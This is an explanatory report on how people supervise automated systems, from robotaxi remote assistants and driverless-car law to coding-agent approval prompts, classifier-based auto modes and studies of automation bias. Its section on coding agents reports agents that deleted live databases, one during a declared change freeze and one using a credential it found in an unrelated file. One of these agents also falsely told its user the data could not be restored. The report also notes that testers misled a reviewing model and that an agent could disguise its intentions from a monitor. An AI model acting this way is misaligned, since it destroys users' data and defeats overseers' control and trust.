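A driverless car cannot wait for a person to approve its braking, because at 40 miles an hour it travels about 18 metres every second. The rules therefore cover who watches the vehicle, who helps if it gets stuck, and what it does if nobody answers. The EU AI Act adds little for now, because it leaves cars to vehicle-approval law and does not apply Article 14, on human oversight, to them directly.

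### Three different jobs

*Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a regulation that the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, distinguishes three jobs. A safety driver (called a "test driver" in the regulation) sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, watches the road and must be able to take over immediately. A remote driver does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, or tells it to make a safe stop.

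A remote driver depends on a fast video link. If the picture arrives 300 milliseconds late, a car going 40 miles an hour has already travelled more than five metres. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a delay this long can make remote driving dangerous. A remote driver can also steer only one vehicle at a time, which saves the company little labour, whereas a remote assistant can serve dozens because most of them need no help at any given moment.

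Some staff do more than one of these jobs. Tesla told Markey that its staff normally advise the car but may, as a last resort, take control when it is almost stationary and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Under California's definitions, such an employee would presumably become a remote driver on taking control. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its assistants cannot drive a truck remotely.

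### The safety driver who was not watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

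The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, so that the car wouldn't brake violently at false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in. Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash and braked only after it.

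The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and inadequate measures against automation complacency. Automation complacency is the loss of attention that sets in when a system nearly always works, and laboratory research finds it too. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Some months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and a second person would probably have noticed the phone.

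Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she chose to have a show playing. But Uber had designed a car that depended on her in an emergency and gave her hours in which almost nothing happened. It should have expected her attention to fade, and it already had cameras that could have shown this.

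Remote assistants don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, because they respond when the vehicle requests help. This works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help and an assistant is free to answer.

### What the law asks

Germany has regulated the remote supervisor's role in detail since 2021. Its road traffic act requires each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervision", the act's term for a natural person who oversees the vehicle. According to the law firm Rödl & Partner, this person may approve or specify manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle, but the vehicle plans and carries out all the steering itself.

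Suppose a fallen tree blocks a lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. The vehicle may not break traffic law on its own initiative, so it first enters a "risk-minimal condition", which a committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, defined as a standstill in the safest possible place. It then proposes a way round the tree and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle drives on. If the supervisor instead specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must remain in a safe state. It must also stop safely by itself if it loses the radio link.

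The supervisor does not have to watch each vehicle continuously, and the act does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance from the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr), as issued, required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, a driving licence and training on the vehicle. Under the ordinance, the company that runs the vehicles must submit a certificate of each supervisor's criminal record and an extract from the register of traffic offences. The company must also prove that someone can deactivate the vehicles and approve manoeuvres at any time, throughout their operating area.

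Bitkom, the German digital industry association, finds this too rigid. In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), it asks for the law to let a legal person, such as a company, act as the technical supervision. This would suit a control room where thirty people work in shifts, but it could make it harder to establish who approved a particular manoeuvre, unless the company had to record that. Germany has separate rules for remote driving, which it has allowed since December 2025 for a five-year trial.

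Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving, a company licensed as the operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The act also says that a vehicle is not driving itself if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot present a car as self-driving if it is safe only while someone in a control room is ready to take over. Most of the practical requirements for operators depend on further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots from spring 2026.

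California sets different standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver needs a state permit, three years with a driving licence, a nearly clean record and no conviction for drunk driving in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid licence, training, and certification for each type of request they handle. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the Department of Motor Vehicles has confirmed that foreign licences count, so assistants can work from abroad.

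California's regulation does not specify how many assistants a company needs, but the company must explain to the department how it decides on the number. Since July 2026, the company has also had to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds and direct its cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official message. The regulation does not limit how long a car can wait for an assistant to respond, even though a car waiting in the wrong place may be the reason the emergency services are calling.

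International rules are less developed. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway while a driver remains in the seat. When the system asks the driver to take over, it must wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing the car to a stop. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a much broader draft regulation on automated driving for a vote in June. The draft would also cover vehicles without a driver, and it relies mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. New UN regulations take about six months to enter into force, so the draft would not have been binding by early December even if it had passed in June.

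### How Waymo's assistants work

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) says that Waymo's remote assistants answer questions that the cars send and do not continuously monitor any vehicle.

According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the car requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. Some questions are trivial, such as whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty. Others concern how to get around an obstacle. The software assigns each request to an available assistant trained in that type of question. According to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, which cites a company blog post, the assistant sees live and recorded views from the car's cameras and a 3D map of what its sensors detect.

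The assistant can then answer the question or suggest a path. The car keeps control and can reject the suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant proposed a route and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to enter the same space. An exchange usually lasts seconds, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant answers. A specially trained team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. If a car has stopped on a fast road, the team can also prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, though as of February 2026 the team had done this only in training.

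In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. The ratio is lower when some of the cars are parked or charging. Waymo refused to give Markey its own ratio, and none of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants step in, so outsiders can't tell whether 70 assistants are enough.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that signals take longer to reach them, typically 250 milliseconds one way compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The extra tenth of a second seems a minor problem for someone who gives advice, since reading the question takes much longer. It matters more whether the assistants know American traffic rules well enough. Waymo trains them on local rules but does not require an American licence.

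The car's ability to reject advice is also a limited protection. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. A car can reject advice that would steer it into a cyclist its sensors have detected, but it is much less able to detect a wrong answer when it requested help because its software could not interpret the situation with confidence.

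### San Francisco loses power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go and waited at the junction for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, explains that the company had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was smaller.

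According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty with them. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

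Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority appears to have confused stops with cars when it described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which the Authority counts at least 63, and emergency workers moved two of those cars.

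The delays disrupted emergency services. According to the Authority, Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The California State Assembly reports that city dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive directly.

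Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Many of the delays occurred because cars were waiting for human approval and nobody was free to give it. Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends that a system block an action when no supervisor can be reached. That is good advice for a payment, which can wait safely, but a car that waits in a traffic lane is a hazard.

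### Why the pool ran out

Sharing assistants between cars saves labour because cars usually need help at different times. The earlier calculation for twenty office agents relied on the same assumption. The assumption fails in a power cut, when many cars need help at once, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road, and each asks for help about once every 40 minutes. That makes 20 requests a minute. If an answer takes 30 seconds, one assistant can handle two requests a minute, so ten could just keep up. The company has 15 to be safe. If requests arrive at random, about one car in ten has to wait, according to a standard queueing formula. The average wait for those cars is six seconds.

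Then the power fails in a district with 300 of the cars, and each of them now needs a confirmation after every three minutes of driving. The 15 assistants can answer 30 requests a minute, which is one per car every ten minutes. Each car therefore drives for three minutes and waits for seven. Even if the other 500 cars need no help, about 210 of the 300 are stopped at a junction at any moment.

| What the company does | Driving between requests | Standing still at each request |
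| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps 15 assistants | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Doubles the staff to 30 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Keeps 15, but cars ask half as often | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Keeps 15, but cars ask a tenth as often | 30 minutes | About half a minute |

To answer every request promptly, the company would need at least 43 assistants for this district alone, nearly three times its whole staff. Few companies would pay for that on an ordinary Saturday. Calling in extra people also takes time, and by then the stationary cars have made the traffic worse. Sharply reducing the number of requests works much faster than adding staff.

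Waymo has mostly chosen to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they ask less often. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals also sets off an alert. But cars now cross more dark junctions without the check that Waymo once thought prudent. Whether this is safe depends on how often the remote assistants used to tell a car not to go, a figure Waymo has not published. If they almost always said yes, the check did little except delay the cars.

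A company can also limit the number of cars on the road. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey in its reply that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, brings in more of them or makes fewer cars available. Limiting cars would have helped in San Francisco if Waymo had taken enough of them off the road before the queue formed, since a car already stuck in traffic can't easily leave the road.

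Clearing a jam also takes someone who can see all the cars together. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the company might have had to move particular cars first. An assistant who gets one car's question at a time can't easily work out the order. In a paper quoted by Smart Cities Dive, the law professor Matthew Wansley and coauthors say regulators should make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. A rehearsal with a few hundred requests would have revealed the shortage of assistants without delaying an ambulance.

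### One pilot, several drones

Aviation rules have traditionally limited how many aircraft one person controls. Under the American rules for small drones, a person may remotely pilot only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, under which one person could oversee several highly automated drones. Deliveries would hardly be economical if each drone needed its own pilot. But a thunderstorm could force twenty drones to change course at once, and a drone, unlike a car, cannot pull over and wait for instructions while its battery runs down. How many drones one person can safely oversee therefore depends largely on how many of them can land safely without help.

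## How do companies supervise agents in offices, software and customer service?

Most agents do ordinary company work, where few laws specify who must supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions that agents running on the company's Claude models took through tools. Nearly half were software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. An employer that uses an agent to screen applicants will have to follow the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, but one that uses an agent to repair its website mostly decides for itself how closely to supervise the agent.

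In late 2025, most companies still supervised their agents closely. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners, 74% relied on people to check the agents' output. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that 68% of the agents in that survey took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Coding agents now often work for much longer than that, and this has changed how people supervise them.

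### Prompts, rules and sandboxes

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout. The agent reads the code, edits two files and then needs to run a test script. Traditionally, it stops, shows her the command and waits for her to approve or reject it. This permission prompt is an approval gate for a single action, and one long session can produce hundreds.

She can reduce the number with rules. OpenAI lets users of Codex, its coding agent, set rules that allow commands starting with particular words, forbid them, or make the agent ask first. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, the program around the model enforces such rules. A written instruction never to delete anything affects what the model tries to do, but not what the program lets it do.

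Rules that automatically approve an agent's commands fail when they are too broad. Someone tired of approving Python scripts may allow every command that begins with "python", but this permits almost anything, because a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving actions one at a time or leaving the review to a model.

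An isolated workspace, or sandbox, limits what a command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a user's own computer can typically touch only the current project and has no network access by default. The developer can let the agent run its tests there without reading each command. A faulty script might ruin the project folder, which she can restore from an earlier version, but it can't reach the shop's customer records. Many tasks need the network, however. For its own staff, OpenAI lets the agent contact expected websites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

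### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone is weak evidence of how much attention they pay, because most of the commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval before it starts work, which is better evidence. The comparison is still imperfect, because people have preferences about a plan that they don't have about a routine command.

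A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for a type of shell command.

Reading an approval prompt doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show the contents of the script, which could be harmful.

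Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The sample was not representative, but the finding is plausible because a later review of the code may not reveal that the agent deleted a file or leaked a password.

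Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. For example, a program that learned from a developer's last fifty clicks might treat a command as trusted when she had only stopped reading it.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that as people gained experience with Claude Code, they moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") towards monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with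 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that users stop the actions that matter. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

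The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and requested approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%. These figures may already be out of date because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code's new default mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

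All these figures come from one supplier, Anthropic, which used them to argue against laws requiring a person to approve every action. Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Claude judged that 73% of the actions taken through tools had a human in the loop, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. On the other hand, Anthropic could not see whether its customers' staff reviewed the work later. The results may not apply to other office work, such as emailing clients, because an email can't be tested before it is sent the way code can be tested before release.

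### Letting a model answer the prompts

Both companies now offer a mode in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, ran without review. A classifier checked most other actions, first with a quick yes-or-no decision that erred towards blocking, then with a slower review of anything flagged. The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent could not talk it into approving an action. When blocked, the agent looked for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision went back to the user.

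To compare this mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

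The experiment probably understates what a careful developer can do, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, people would have to do several times better on their own code to match the classifier.

The classifier also makes mistakes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, though he prefers auto mode to constant prompts. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, an earlier version missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

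Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But those models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, so it is hard to tell from the tests how much the classifier adds.

OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. A developer who would have faced 720 prompts therefore sees three, and has more reason to read them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewing model, and that an agent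 hiding its intentions could make its requests look harmless.

Auto mode became the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its other apps. Its published test results cover only Claude Code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

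In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

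SaaStr says it warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. But this freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing in the platform enforced it. Replit also used a single database for testing and live data, so a command the agent issued during development affected real records.

Separating the two databases and giving the agent no way to change the live one would have prevented the loss. Replit announced such a separation within days. It also promised a planning-only mode, which would have helped if Lemkin had used it during the freeze, and better recovery tools, which limit the damage. Requiring approval for deletions might also have worked, but a user who had been approving commands for nine days could easily have approved the deletion too.

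According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. Changes it makes to the structure of the test database reach the live one only when the user publishes a new version. The platform flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. The user still has to pay attention, because if she does not confirm that a column was only renamed, the platform deletes the data in it.

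Separation also fails if the agent can find another way into the live system. In April 2026, a coding agent was working in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command wiped the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The token should have been out of the agent's reach and should not have allowed backups to be deleted.

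None of these controls helps when a person follows an agent's bad advice. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon said one failure of its retail site happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was in the loop and had the authority to act but lacked the correct information.

### Handing a customer to a person

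A customer-service agent may need to pass a case to a person even when it has applied company policy correctly. A phone company might require a handoff if the customer asks for one, two attempts to solve the problem have failed, a refund exceeds €100, or someone mentions a death or serious debt. The employee who takes over should receive the whole conversation, including anything the agent has promised, and needs the authority to change the result.

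Having employees take over conversations from an agent costs money. If the agent has 10,000 conversations a day and 15% of them need a person for eight minutes, the company needs 34 employees who each spend six hours a day on these cases. The company can employ fewer people if it makes them hard for customers to reach.

Some laws now give customers a right to reach a person. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have given consumers who deal with online tools, such as chatbots, a right to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Spain passed a broader customer-service law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It requires large companies and suppliers of basic services, such as energy and telecoms, to let customers speak to a person and, as a rule, to answer 95% of calls asking for one within three minutes.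 The GDPR's right to human intervention is narrower because it applies to solely automated decisions with serious effects, not to an ordinary question about a bill.

Even so, an employee who can only read the agent's answer aloud would satisfy a rule about waiting times.

### The chatbot that promised a refund

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

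In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, for wrong information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer and lost money.

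The ruling is a limited precedent, partly because it is not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes. The tribunal also rejected Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms because the airline did not submit them. Another company might have a stronger defence if it submitted terms that disclaim its chatbot's answers, although consumer law can restrict such terms.

The tribunal required reasonable care, not that anyone supervise the chatbot. A company might meet that standard by testing the answers or having the chatbot quote the policy word for word. Liability this small would rarely justify spending more. If one conversation in a thousand contained a C$650 mistake and one affected customer in ten pursued it, the expected cost would be 6.5 cents a conversation. No company would pay an employee C$2 to check each answer to avoid that cost, though it would have good reason to correct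 a mistake it knew about.

### Complaints about removed posts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms other than the smallest to let users complain free of charge about content moderation decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Under Article 20(6), appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which cannot be made solely by automated means. Software may still make the original decision alone, so a person has to become involved only if the user complains.

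The rule doesn't say how much the staff must do. An employee who confirms fifty rejected complaints with one click is arguably supervising those decisions, though one could object, as with rubber-stamping under the GDPR, that they are still "solely" automated. Reviewers also need enough information to judge a complaint. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that the appeal systems of Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their side or supply evidence. A reviewer in such a system has little more information than the software had.

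The largest platforms must report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. In the first reports, from autumn 2023, TikTok counted 6,125 moderators for the EU. X listed 2,294 with English as their main language, 81 with German and one with Polish. The Commission said that X's next report, in March 2024, showed that its team was almost 20% smaller and covered seven EU languages, down from eleven. A single Polish speaker cannot provide qualified review for a whole country, though these totals don't show how long moderators spend on each complaint. Platforms must also report how many complaints led them to reverse a decision, which is better evidence of whether the review is real.

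### Pressure from courts, contracts and customers

Where no statute requires supervision, a company has most reason to supervise an agent whose mistakes it will have to pay for. If an agent destroys the data of the company that deployed it, that company usually bears the loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes software makers liable for some destroyed data, but not for data used professionally. A European company in Lemkin's position would therefore have to rely on its contract with the provider to recover its loss, and such contracts commonly cap what the provider owes.

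This gives the deployer a strong reason to be careful but puts less pressure on the provider, which may be the only one able to separate the databases. The two can also disagree about who made the mistake. Amazon was both provider and deployer when its coding agent Kiro was involved in an outage in December 2025. It blamed "user error, not AI error", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had broader permissions than expected. Amazon still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, as The Stack reports.

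Contracts can require supervision. Many business customers insist that their software suppliers pass security audits, in which auditors commonly check that someone approved each change before release, whether a person or an agent wrote it. In customer service, contracts can discourage supervision. Intercom launched its support agent, Fin, at 99 cents for each conversation it resolved, and has counted some conversations as resolved when the customer left without asking for more help. Under such a contract, the provider earns nothing when the agent hands a conversation to a person, but may be paid when the customer gives up.

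Customers can pressure companies by leaving. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. A year later, its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. Replit, too, probably fixed its databases so quickly because Lemkin's posts had alarmed its customers.

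All these pressures depend on someone noticing the mistake. Moffatt noticed because the airline refused to pay a refund that its chatbot had promised. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no reduced fare exists, she may pay the full price and never learn she had reason to complain.

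## Do human supervisors catch the mistakes of automated systems?

Human supervisors catch some mistakes, often fewer than half, and they also reject some correct work. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the mistakes. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many mistakes a supervisor has missed.

One reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The review suggests that generative AI could plausibly make the bias more common, because fluent, assured language can inspire more confidence than the content deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly.

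People also lose vigilance, as the safety driver in the Tempe crash did. A radiologist with automation bias may study an X-ray carefully and still defer to the AI, while one who has lost vigilance barely looks at the X-ray. A warning might help the inattentive radiologist but do little for the one who looked and deferred.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

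| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Correct suggestions may explain part of each gap by improving the ratings in the middle column, so the table doesn't show how much wrong advice lowered accuracy compared with no advice. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 later cases, which is probably more often than a hospital would tolerate. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

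The AI's false alarms misled inexperienced doctors more than very experienced ones in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine doctors looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced doctors called the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced doctors called it normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. With so few doctors, the difference may reflect the particular people tested.

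A person can also recognise the right answer and still act on the wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, radiology residents rated breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the resident chose the correct rating, the resident still changed the recommendation to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. Residents gave a wrong rating but the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations. A hospital that checked only the ratings would have missed many of the wrong recommendations.

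### Do overseers correct discriminatory advice?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

The applicants were 528 members of the public, who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well each applicant had done. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

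Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third worked alone, a third saw recommendations from a fair model and a third saw recommendations from a generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals given the generic model followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair model, while those using the generic model favoured men. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

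However, even when a model clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Over thousands of choices, this slight but consistent influence was enough to change which group did better.

A clerk who overturns four of 8,400 refusals is probably not reviewing them, but a high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are correcting errors. Recruiters who reject nearly half of an AI's recommendations may be acting on their own preferences. People's choices in this experiment partly reflected such preferences, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

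The experiment's design may have made discrimination more likely. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well but nothing extra for treating applicants fairly, and the generic models were slightly more accurate. But many real employers set similar incentives, and participants said in interviews that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The experiment shows that a warning was not enough to prevent discrimination, but it can't show whether the warning had any effect, because no group used the generic model without one.

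### When the AI is better than its supervisor

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

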